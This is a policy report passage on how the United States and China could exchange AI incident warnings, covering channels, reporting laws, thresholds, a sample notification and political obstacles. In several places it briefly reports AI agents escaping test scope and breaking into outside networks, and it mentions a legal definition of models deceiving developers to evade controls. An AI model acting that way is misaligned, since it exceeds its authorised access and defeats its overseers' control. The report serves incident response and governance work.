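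Companies can compare evidence much faster than ministries, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July. They can also exchange more detail, since their engineers already understand the logs. In the United States, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration have developed classifiers that detect dangerous requests about nuclear technology. They are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, according to the Asia Society.

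OpenAI's missed alarms support the Center for American Progress's view that self-policing is too weak. A company may also hesitate to share embarrassing information. Government reporting rules could overcome some of that reluctance, but then the labs would no longer be policing themselves.

Distrust between American and Chinese labs is a bigger obstacle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training its own model on Fable's outputs. Anthropic would therefore have good reason not to share the signs it uses to spot suspicious accounts with Chinese labs, since they could help somebody distil its models without getting caught. On the Chinese side, Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude after a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in the model, according to Xiao.

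Even American rivals find cooperation difficult. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models. The leading Chinese and American labs are unlikely to get further than that soon in direct exchanges. Banks and payment platforms could more easily start by sharing indicators of fraud, because they have no frontier models to protect.

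### A third party

An international body could collect reports from many countries and pass them on, as the IAEA does for stolen nuclear material. It could also hide the identity of a company that reported a near miss. If relations between the US and China broke down, other members would keep the system running. Victims in other countries would also receive warnings.

The United States and China would have difficulty agreeing on an international body for sharing AI threat information. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) identifies the role of the United Nations in AI governance as a point of disagreement between them. Most of the alternatives are aligned with one side. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026, and some in Washington see it as a rival to an American-led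 coalition on AI supply chains. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has brought together government testing bodies since 2024, left China out.

Other governments are discussing AI governance without waiting for the US and China to agree. Incident sharing came up at the summer's summits, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, and the UN held its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. These efforts could produce common reporting forms, which the US and China could adopt without joining the same organisation.

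Elmgren and Koh prefer a bilateral channel because two participants can coordinate more easily and bring fewer competing agendas. MacCarthy and Schonander would let the bilateral talks grow later into an international network of specialists, as long as it stayed out of regulation. Starting with two countries makes sense for urgent alerts. For incident statistics, a wider group would be better from the start, because two countries may have too few cases to reveal a pattern.

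### Publishing and nothing more

Public disclosure requires no agreement. Chinese officials and engineers can already read OpenAI's and Anthropic's detailed reports on their runaway agents. By September, the public record also included a Chinese model. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that had acted outside the intended scope of safety tests.

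The Center for American Progress would extend this openness to research. It wants both countries to publish their latest work on alignment, which aims to make models do what people intend, and on keeping models under control. It argues that the Americans might benefit even if only they published, because Chinese developers could build the methods into models that people everywhere download. The think tank quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who believes that honestly showing what American labs observe is a powerful way to influence China.

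Attackers also read published reports, so a company must leave out any weakness that nobody has fixed. Publication also often comes late. OpenAI agents used a German wiki for two months before two outside researchers noticed. Governments can also restrict what their own agencies release. In June 2026, American officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its model evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order.

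Public reports also give governments no way to question each other privately. If an American model attacked Chinese hospitals, Beijing would want to know within hours whether the US government had ordered the attack, and a company's report three weeks later would not help much.

### Matching the form to the purpose

The table compares how the five forms would probably work between the United States and China. Its ratings are rough, and a good design could improve several of them.

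| Form | Speed | Detail possible | Leak risk | Political cost | Dependence on goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing government dialogue | Weeks or months | High for methods and past incidents | Medium: experts may reveal more than they intend | High: critics can attack every meeting | High: either government can cancel |
| Emergency line | Minutes to hours, if somebody answers | Limited to urgent facts | Low to medium: an alert can reveal a model's abilities | Low, as both governments have already announced a channel | High at the worst moment |
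| Company-to-company exchange | Hours | High, including indicators | High: rivals may learn how a company detects misuse | Medium: companies may face charges of helping a rival | High: companies need mutual trust and their governments' permission |
| Third party | Days or longer | Medium, with names removed | Medium: more people see the reports | High until the countries agree on a body | Medium: other members can keep it going |
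| Public disclosure only | Days to months | Low to medium | Low for deliberate secrets, but attackers can read everything | Low | Low: the other government need not take part |

Routine warnings about criminals need to be fast and detailed, so the organisations that see the crimes should exchange warnings directly where they can, as banks could with fraud. For misuse of advanced AI models, labs could send sanitised reports to their own governments, which would pass them to the other government. This would be slower, but it would not require a US lab such as Anthropic to trust a Chinese lab such as Moonshot.

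Only an emergency line is fast enough for crisis communication. The two countries should not wait for a full standing dialogue before setting one up, since two named technical contacts could begin exchanging test messages within weeks. But the countries would still need to agree on definitions, replace staff who leave and review the alerts, and the dialogue Godek and Elmgren propose would give them a place to do so.

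Safety practices can be shared more slowly. A standing dialogue suits methods that need explanation, such as how to build a test environment that an AI agent cannot escape, while researchers can publish the rest. Publication is also the form of exchange most likely to continue if the governments stop talking, so companies have a reason to write public incident reports that a foreign hospital could use without asking follow-up questions.

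## Preparing, sending and answering a report

A report about an AI incident begins when a company notices something wrong and tells its government. Officials decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to the other government, lawyers check what the government may disclose, and analysts remove the details they want to protect. The recipient has to confirm that the message is genuine, act on it and reply. Both governments then review what happened. The report can fail at any of these steps, usually because it arrives late or contains too little to be useful.

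### From the company to its government

In 2026 Anthropic overlooked some of its models' intrusions for months, and OpenAI kept testing despite warning signs. The Frontier Model Forum considers it substantially helpful to prepare, for example by designating a response team, writing playbooks and testing ways to alert senior staff.

California also protects some employees who report a danger without going through their manager. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an AI developer may not punish employees who handle safety incidents for telling federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that these protections don't cover outside firms that test models,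 although they may be the first to notice a problem.

Once a company knows about an incident, its legal duty to report depends on where it operates.

| Place | What the law covers | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents involving the largest AI models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
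| New York | Critical safety incidents involving the largest AI models | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| China, network incidents | Incidents above set levels of harm | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 hours for central government bodies, 4 hours for most others | In force since November 2025 |
| China, software flaws | Weaknesses that a maker learns of in its own network products | 48 hours | In force since September 2021 |

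California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The theft of a model or a loss of control over one counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

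The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. Only the deception clause of California's law could apply, and lawyers could argue for weeks over whether it does, because the agents were taking a test of hacking, not deception. The law might therefore not have required OpenAI to report the most severe incident of its kind the company has found.

Reports in California go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which runs a confidential portal for developers and the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office may choose to forward a report to the federal government, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and national security. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the minimum yearly revenue for a developer to count as "large" under the law.

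New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law's 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that investigates slowly therefore has more time to report. The law firm Davis Polk writes that reports will go to the state's Department of Financial Services.

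Neither state office takes part in the talks with Beijing, so a report could go to the correct office under state law without reaching anyone who can alert China. Both states allow federal reporting rules to replace their own. The federal mandate that the White House began preparing in October could fix this if it requires reports to go to the officials who run the incident channel.

China's deadlines are much shorter. The incidents covered by its network rules include leaks of data on more than a million people and direct losses above 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000). An organisation that doesn't yet know the cause may send the basic facts first and add the rest later. Under these rules, Beijing should learn of a major attack on Chinese hospitals within hours. But local officials in Wuhan held back news of the COVID-19 outbreak in 2019, despite a system designed for fast reporting.

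The Chinese rules mainly cover incidents on an organisation's own networks, so a Chinese lab whose agents broke into somebody else's network might have no clear deadline for reporting it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report users' illegal activities to the authorities, but set no deadline in hours.

The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement does not fill these gaps. The Forum distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions, from incident reporting, which follows a specific event and normally goes one way, to an authority. It takes no part in mandatory reporting, so a warning can circulate among American labs for days without any official seeing it.

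Al-Sayed (2026) thinks in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that this dependence on companies weakens the comparison with the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. A government that moves its own missile already knows what to put in the message, but when it reports an AI incident, it knows only what a company has told it. Al-Sayed thinks a similar channel for AI would be pointless without regulation that holds the companies accountable.

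Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting within both countries is underdeveloped, but would start the channel now because waiting for better systems could take too long. They have the stronger case on attacks that victims can detect themselves, since Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Al-Sayed's objection is harder to answer for a failure inside a lab, which nobody outside may notice.

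### Deciding whether the incident counts

Officials who receive a company's report need a threshold to judge it against. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China have no shared criteria for deciding which incidents deserve a warning, and no agreed way of reacting to one. EconoTimes, which relays his argument, adds that one government could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack.

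Existing thresholds are far apart. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy paper, would have governments report within 48 hours any AI incident that does one of the following:

- kills or seriously harms more than one person
- causes losses of more than $200,000
- seriously breaches or disrupts critical infrastructure for over an hour.

California's damage figure of $1 billion is 5,000 times higher, and almost nothing would qualify under it. A $200,000 threshold would include many ordinary extortion attacks. The criminal Anthropic described in 2025 sometimes demanded more than twice that amount from one victim. An officer who receives dozens of such notices a day may overlook the one that matters. With either figure, nobody can add up the losses in the first hours.

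Thresholds based on damage also miss harmless events that look hostile. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that publishes health insurance statistics. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to the Chinese government, Beijing would have had good reason to suspect American spies. In a military example from Lawfare, an American autonomous system loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and Washington wants to tell Chinese forces that the system's behaviour is unintended.

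A better threshold would be met in either of two cases. The first is ongoing or likely serious harm to life or essential services that could affect the other country or that the other country could help to stop. The second is unauthorised entry by an AI system into the other country's government networks or critical infrastructure, regardless of the damage. An official can usually tell whether either case applies without knowing the incident's cause or cost. Smaller incidents can go into the routine exchange.

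*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes cases, such as an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, in which either government might have only minutes to judge whether the other was responsible. In such cases, a duty officer needs permission to send a first notice before a minister has seen it. Waiting for certainty will be the most common temptation at this step, but it could take too long.

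### What the lawyers have to clear

American law allows officials to send a useful notice if they write it from the company's evidence and keep intelligence in a separate file. Under the 2009 executive order on classified information, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or has had produced for it. A lab's own logs are therefore not normally classified, but a summary that mixes them with intercepted messages probably is. Details of nuclear weapon design are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act treats them as secret from the moment they exist.

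Export controls cover software and technical knowledge as well as chips. A company would generally need a licence to send working attack software to a Chinese ministry. But the controls exempt published information, and since 2022 the rules on intrusion tools have also exempted technical knowledge exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to a cyber incident. Officials wrote that exemption for network defence, so lawyers would still have to decide whether it covers, for example, prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards.

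Antitrust law can apply when competing companies exchange the information themselves. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to harm competition. A 2015 law gave companies firmer protection, but it lapsed in September 2025 and Congress at first revived it for only a few months. Companies should check that it is in force before relying on it. Either way, exchanging malware signatures is much safer legally than agreeing with a competitor to delay a model's release.

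Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted commercial transactions that give China access to bulk American personal data, including financial data on more than 10,000 people. The rule exempts the government's official business. A bank that wants to exchange long lists of accounts used for fraud with a Chinese bank may therefore need to go through the government or send only a few accounts at a time.

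Chinese law gives the state more control over what leaves the country. The 2021 rule on software flaws requires makers to report them to the industry ministry within 48 hours. It also forbids people to disclose an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation except the maker. A Chinese researcher who finds a flaw in American hospital software may therefore report it to the software's maker, but not to the hospitals or the US government.

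In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software tool, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. The suspension gave other Chinese firms a clear reason to tell the state first.

The rule also affects what Americans can safely send. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, concluded in 2023 that flaws reported under the rule can reach the Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations. An American company that tells a Chinese software maker about an unpatched flaw in its product should assume that the Chinese state will know about it within two days.

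Two broader Chinese laws discourage people from sharing information. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, also protects "work secrets", meaning information that could cause harm if leaked but isn't a state secret. A hospital manager can't easily tell what counts as a work secret, so the safest choice is to say nothing.

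Both governments could reduce the delay by having their lawyers approve the form in advance instead of reviewing every message. A duty officer could then send any entry that fits an approved field and comes from a company's own evidence, and consult a lawyer only about the rest. Otherwise, several reviewers could each reasonably take a few hours while the attackers move to new servers.

### Choosing what to leave out

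*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four risks in working with a rival on AI safety. The discussion mainly concerns joint research, but an incident report could create each of these risks.

| Risk | How an incident report could create it |
|---|---|
| Advancing AI abilities everywhere | The report explains a safety technique that also makes agents more capable |
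| Helping the rival more than the sender | It includes prompts that drew an unusually strong performance from a model |
| Exposing other sensitive information | It shows how a hospital network or power grid fits together |
| Giving someone an opening to do harm | A file attached to it carries malware |

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of cooperation. They think rivals can cooperate more easily on shared protocols and on research into verification, meaning ways to check claims about an AI system, than on shared infrastructure or joint evaluations of models. Standards for reporting AI incidents count as protocols, and agreeing on them reveals little because both countries mostly write down what they already know.

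That favourable judgement applies more to the blank form than to a completed one. A completed form resembles an evaluation result, since it shows what a model did in a real incident and perhaps how to make it do so again. The blank form could also cause disputes, because governments and companies often use standard-setting to advance their own interests, as Bucknall and colleagues note. For example, a definition that covered escaped agents but not misuse of open-weight models would leave the United States to do most of the reporting.

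A detailed warning about an attack can give readers enough information to repeat it. Microsoft has had this problem with a programme through which it tells security firms about flaws in its products shortly before it releases the fixes. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for leaking such information. In July 2025 hackers, including groups that Microsoft linked to the Chinese state, exploited flaws in its SharePoint software. Microsoft investigated whether information from the programme had leaked again, but no leak has been publicly proved in that case.

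Microsoft then stopped giving "proof of concept" code, which shows how an attack works, to members in countries that require firms to report flaws to the government, including China. These members now get a general written description at the same time as the repair. This is close to a sanitised report, and it suggests that governments could tell defenders what to look for while withholding working code and unrepaired flaws.

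A warning can also reveal how the sender detected the attack and what the sender missed. If a notice lists 12 of a gang's 15 servers, a reader with links to the gang learns which three are still undiscovered. If it gives the exact minute when an agent began copying files, the reader learns that somebody was recording that machine. Analysts can reduce this risk by rounding the times, sending only indicators that victims could have found themselves, or citing a public source for the same fact. Intelligence agencies already write "tear lines", short versions of secret reports that people without clearance may read.

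Analysts can easily remove too much detail from a report, because their superiors are more likely to blame them for a leak than for a vague warning. The warning "Criminals are using AI to attack hospitals" reveals nothing sensitive, but it is too vague for a hospital's security staff to act on.

### An invented example

A rough calculation can help an official choose between a full report, a sanitised one and silence. Sending pays when p × L is greater than q × C, where:

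- p is the chance that the recipient's action averts the sender's loss
- L is the size of that loss
- q is the chance that someone exploits the disclosure
- C is the cost to the sender if that happens.

Suppose a gang is attacking American hospitals through a server in China, and the attack will cost the hospitals another $200 million unless someone shuts the server down. A full report would include how an American company found the server. If the gang or a hostile agency learned the method and evaded it, future attacks would cost the United States $400 million. Both figures are invented.

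| Choice | Expected benefit (p × L) | Expected cost (q × C) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.3 × $200m = $60m | 0.05 × $400m = $20m | $40m |
| Sanitised report | 0.25 × $200m = $50m | 0.01 × $400m = $4m | $46m |
| Silence | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The sanitised report is better because removing the method lowers the expected cost by $16 million and the expected benefit by only $10 million. Small changes would reverse this result. The full report would be better if the chance of someone exploiting it were below 3.5%, if the hospitals stood to lose more than $320 million, or if the detail missing from the sanitised version cut the chance of success below 22%. Each percentage point in the chance of success is worth $2 million, so the sanitised report would also lose its advantage if the delay from sanitising lowered that chance by another three points.

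With the other figures unchanged, sending nothing is better than sending the sanitised report only if the chance of success falls below 2% or the cost of exposure rises above $5 billion. An official who suspects that the recipient's own agents run the server should assume a very low p and a high q, and will probably send nothing, or only advice to defenders.

The formula counts only the sender's losses. If the gang were attacking only Chinese hospitals, L would be zero and, under the formula, the United States would have no reason to send a warning. But a government that expects warnings in return does have a reason to send one. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within a few points, so the $6 million difference between the two reports means little. The calculation is most useful for showing officials which of their guesses matters most.

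### The notification, field by field

Elmgren and Koh suggest building a common template from existing work, such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents, the public AI Incident Database and a classification of AI harms from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. California's much simpler form covers the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

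*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* also proposes including the model card (the developer's standard description of a model), the nature of the failure, whether anyone has contained it, its impact and the planned follow-up. Most of these belong in a first message, but the model card could wait because a hospital under attack doesn't need it.

The draft below continues the example of the invented hospital attack. The sender needs to include only what it knows at the time, as under the nuclear accident convention.

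| Field | Invented entry | Purpose or caution |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number | Notification 7. Real incident, not a test | The other types are test, question, update, correction and all-clear |
| Sender and time | US duty officer, 14:20 UTC. Call back on the number already on file | A forger could supply a false number |
| Threshold | Serious harm to essential services; a server in China is involved | Shows why the recipient is getting the message |
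| What is happening | AI agents are copying patient records and locking hospital computers | Describes actions and leaves out motives |
| Start and current state | Began about eight hours ago and is spreading | A rounded time protects the method of detection |
| Impact so far | About 40 hospitals offline; deaths unknown | "Unknown" is better than a guess |
| AI system | A commercial model, used through stolen accounts | Name the model only if the recipient needs the name |
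| Containment | The developer has closed the accounts; some agents are still running | Tells the recipient whether the danger has passed |
| Confidence | Known: one server controls the agents. Suspected: extortion. Unknown: who is responsible | Keeps a suspicion from turning into a fact as people repeat it |
| Indicators | Two server addresses and one file signature, as plain text | No attachments and no unrepaired flaws |
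| Request | Disconnect the server at the first address within two hours and keep its records | A recipient can act faster on a specific request |
| Handling | Hospitals and network operators may see this. Do not publish it for three days | The sender cannot enforce this |
| Standing statement | This message neither admits fault nor accuses any government | Identical in every message |
| Next update | 18:20 UTC, even if there is no news | The recipient will notice if it does not arrive |

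The standing statement has a European precedent. The European Commission's template for serious AI incidents states that a company does not admit wrongdoing by reporting one, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The principle would be weaker between governments, since no court could stop a politician from quoting a notification as a confession. But officials who send a notification could still cite the statement when colleagues accuse them of admitting guilt.

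Numbered options for the type, threshold and containment fields would reduce the need for translation. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on what each number means. Al-Sayed sees this preparation as one of the main benefits of short formatted messages, because writing the format forces governments to think through technical and organisational questions they might otherwise postpone.

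### Receiving, acting and replying

The recipient's duty officer must confirm that the message is genuine. A digital signature shows that it came from the right system, and a call to the number on file shows that a person there meant to send it. The officer should acknowledge receipt without waiting for either check, since doing so doesn't commit the government to anything. Once the message is verified, the officer can send the indicators to technical staff and the rest to diplomats at the same time. If technical staff have to wait for diplomats to read the message, the server may keep running in the meantime.

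A second reply, within a few hours, could use one of four standard answers: "we see the same thing", "we do not see it", "we have acted" or "we cannot act". "We do not see it" is useful even if the sender doubts it, because the sender then knows to check its own evidence or provide another indicator. Technical staff can test the claims without trusting the sender, in this example by checking whether the addresses appear in Chinese network records.

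A recipient may also refuse to believe a genuine warning. In March 2024 the United States told Russia privately that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow, and its embassy issued a public alert about concerts and other large gatherings. President Vladimir Putin dismissed the public warnings as blackmail. Three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall. Russian officials said the American information had been too general, while American officials told reporters they had named the hall.

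In December 2017, Putin telephoned Trump to thank him for CIA information that had helped prevent an attack in St Petersburg. Relations were much worse by 2024, after two years of war in Ukraine. That may explain why Russia received the 2024 warning differently, although two cases aren't enough to tell. The dispute over the concert hall warning shows why both governments should keep an identical copy of every message, so that nobody can argue later about how specific a warning was.

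The review should happen while people still remember their decisions, perhaps within 30 days. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* would assign it to a group of developers from both countries, and reports would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties. Developers understand the evidence, but they would be judging competitors and might learn their secrets. Government engineers could run the review instead and invite the company concerned to explain its part.

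The most useful record for reviewers would list when the incident began, when someone noticed it, when the government heard, when the message went out and when the recipient acted. The longest gap between these times shows what to repair first. Reviews tend to fail because they turn into arguments about blame, or because nobody schedules them once the emergency has passed.

### False alarms, deception and silence

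In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write a mistaken report about a Chinese ship, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). The report circulated across the US military during the war with Iran, CNN revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An incident channel could carry a similar error to a second government within minutes.

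Officials will probably use AI to summarise logs and translate messages because it is fast. A person should check every factual field against the original evidence before the message goes out. Some false alarms will get through anyway, and a channel that never produces any probably has too high a threshold for reporting. False alarms do little damage if the request matches the sender's confidence. A suspicion is enough to justify asking the other government to check its records, but asking it to disconnect a hospital network requires much better evidence. The sender also needs a quick way to withdraw a mistaken notice without apologising.

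A government might describe its own espionage as an accident, or invent an incident to see how the other side responds and what it already knows. A criminal might forge a notification so that a country shuts down its own systems. Plain text and call-backs would stop most forgeries. Against a lying government, the best defence is to act only on details that technical staff can check, and to reveal no more than is needed when answering questions. Because both governments keep old messages, a false account that investigators later disprove would also make the sender's next warning less believable, but this deters only a sender that expects to need the channel again.

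Silence is as ambiguous here as in the IAEA's smuggling database, and it may also mean that a notice is held up in legal review. A short monthly message reporting "nothing above the threshold" would make silence easier to interpret, because an official would have to lie in writing to hide an incident. A government that gets no receipt should resend the message through a second route, such as its embassy, before judging the other side's intentions.

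### Signs that a channel works

People outside government can't read the messages, but the two governments could publish enough for them to judge whether the channel is in use.

| Sign | Encouraging result | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Drills | Both governments confirm several a year, including some at night or on holidays | Staff may have known the date |
| Response times | A receipt within minutes and a technical answer within hours | A machine can send a receipt while nobody reads the message |
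| Routine traffic | Messages in nearly every week of the year | Officials may send trivial messages to raise the count |
| Matching totals | One government's count of messages sent equals the other's count received | The totals reveal nothing about quality |
| Use by defenders | Hospitals or companies confirm that a warning from the other country reached them | Governments may hide where a warning came from |

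The slowest response time is more informative than the average. If a government answers nine reports in ten minutes each and a tenth in two days, its average is almost five hours. That is far from any of the actual times, and the slow answer may have been to the most important report. Matching totals from the two governments would be the hardest sign to fake, because both would have to take part in the deception.

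The number of serious incidents reported is a poor measure because it also depends on how willing companies are to report them. In 2027, California will produce its first yearly summary of critical safety incidents, which will not name companies. If a state summary included an incident that clearly met the US-China threshold, but the federal government had sent no notification that month, outsiders would know that the report had stopped somewhere between the company and the channel.

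## Political barriers and how an exchange might survive them

China's foreign ministry cut off eight kinds of contact with the United States on 5 August 2022, two days after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, left Taiwan. Beijing claims Taiwan and treated her visit as a challenge to that claim. The ministry cancelled three sets of military meetings and suspended climate talks and cooperation on illegal drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance in criminal cases and the return of illegal migrants. An American investigator tracing a ransomware gang through Chinese servers that autumn could have expected little official help from China.

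| What Beijing stopped | When it resumed | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | November 2022 | 3 months |
| Defence policy talks | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Cooperation against illegal drugs | January 2024 | 18 months |
| Maritime safety meetings | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Talks between regional commanders | September 2024 | 25 months |

Suspending talks is a convenient punishment because it does little harm to the government that does it and can be reversed at any time. It works only if the other government wants the talks more. Beijing kept the contacts it needed. Three weeks after the suspensions, Chinese regulators agreed to let American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. Without that agreement, the companies would have faced expulsion from American stock exchanges. Beijing would find it harder to suspend an AI exchange that regularly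 gave Chinese banks and hospitals useful warnings than one that mainly reassured Washington.

Beijing used the same punishment in July 2024, when it halted nuclear arms control talks after one meeting because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Washington does this too. In February 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because of the Chinese balloon over the United States.

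The next test could again come from Taiwan. Harding (2026) writes in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the White House was still reviewing an arms package for the island worth more than $14 billion. If Trump approves it, Beijing will have to decide whether the AI Dialogue is among the contacts it stops.

### How the drug talks restarted

Biden and Xi agreed in Woodside in November 2023 to resume cooperation against drugs. The next day the US Commerce Department removed a Chinese police forensic institute from its export blacklist. The department had listed the institute in 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang, and Beijing had complained that the listing made cooperation on drugs harder. A joint working group first met in Beijing in January 2024, and that September China put controls on three chemicals used to make fentanyl.

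The concession probably helped, though the leaders' meeting may have mattered more. The concession also carried a risk, because a government that gets something for resuming talks has a reason to suspend them again. Washington later tried pressure, and in 2025 Trump imposed tariffs of up to 20% on Chinese goods over fentanyl, then halved them after China promised tighter controls. The United States was still asking China to restrict fentanyl ingredients at the September 2026 summit, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026), although by then the two countries' police were solving cases together.

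Drug investigations can resume after 18 months because traffickers will still be in business, but an AI incident will be over long before then. For a channel that shares AI threat information, staying open therefore matters much more than being easy to restart.

### A science agreement without AI

The two countries signed an agreement on science and technology in 1979 and renewed it about every five years. By 2023 many in Congress thought it helped China's military and industry more than American science. The Biden administration extended it twice for six months, let it lapse in August 2024 and signed a new five-year version on 13 December.

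The new version covers only basic research between government bodies, in areas such as weather, earthquakes and influenza. It excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI, and adds rules on researchers' safety and equal access to data. Narrowing the agreement saved it but removed the subjects on which the two countries now have the most to tell each other. Negotiators could save an incident channel in the same way, but removing everything controversial could leave the two countries with nothing to share through it.

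### The distillation charges

On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before the AI talks in New York, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, a technique many developers legitimately use on their own models. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that they got around American restrictions by sending requests through resellers called "transfer stations". The agencies thought this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness".

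China's foreign ministry called the charges unfounded. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

The agencies give far more detail than earlier American accusations did, but some of it cannot be right. They say DeepSeek's copying took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, among the copied models. Although the mistake does not refute the charge, which Anthropic and OpenAI have also made, it gives Beijing an easy reason to dismiss the document. A careless date in an incident notification would make the notification easy to dismiss too.

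The charges discourage sharing because the signs of distillation are much like the signs of crime. For example, the agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. An extortion gang using stolen accounts might look the same, so a notice explaining how an American lab caught the gang could teach a distiller what to avoid. Sharing only general signs would partly solve this problem. The agencies published such signs in a document that anyone may share, which suggests that companies need to keep secret only the exact settings of their detection systems, which a hospital does not need.

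Chinese labs have their own reason not to share information. Xiao notes that Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies during the summer's dispute over distillation. A company under that threat would hesitate to send Washington a detailed account of how its model works and what went wrong. Yet Xiao also writes that Hugging Face contained OpenAI's runaway agents in July with help from an open model made by Z.AI, one of the six companies accused in September.

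The accusation did not stop the talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges in New York as candid and constructive. George Chen of The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that the two governments could discuss distillation at later meetings, once they trust each other more. Even then, the governments should keep distillation out of the incident channel, because a duty officer who expects an accusation in every message will read warnings defensively.

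### Chips, export rules and banned models

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department filed a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips. It requires a licence to use such chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for many chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials saw a high risk that the chips would be diverted to China. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

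Beijing protested the restrictions before the meeting. A foreign ministry spokesperson called them economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said the restrictions departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Neither ministry announced a suspension of the AI Dialogue.

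The rule could still make Chinese companies less willing to report. Asia Times notes that Chinese firms have trained models in South-East Asian data centres. If an agent escaped from one of these, an honest report might reveal where the company rents its chips, and so help the US government enforce the rule. A notification therefore should not have to name a data centre unless the recipient needs the name to stop the incident. The US government could also promise not to use notifications to enforce chip controls, but Chinese companies would have good reason to doubt that promise, because nobody could see how American investigators had learned of a violation.

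Export controls have cut off security warnings before. In September 2019 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association whose members tell one another about attacks and software flaws, suspended the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. American restrictions on Huawei had not banned such warnings, but they had made it unclear what the other members could legally share.

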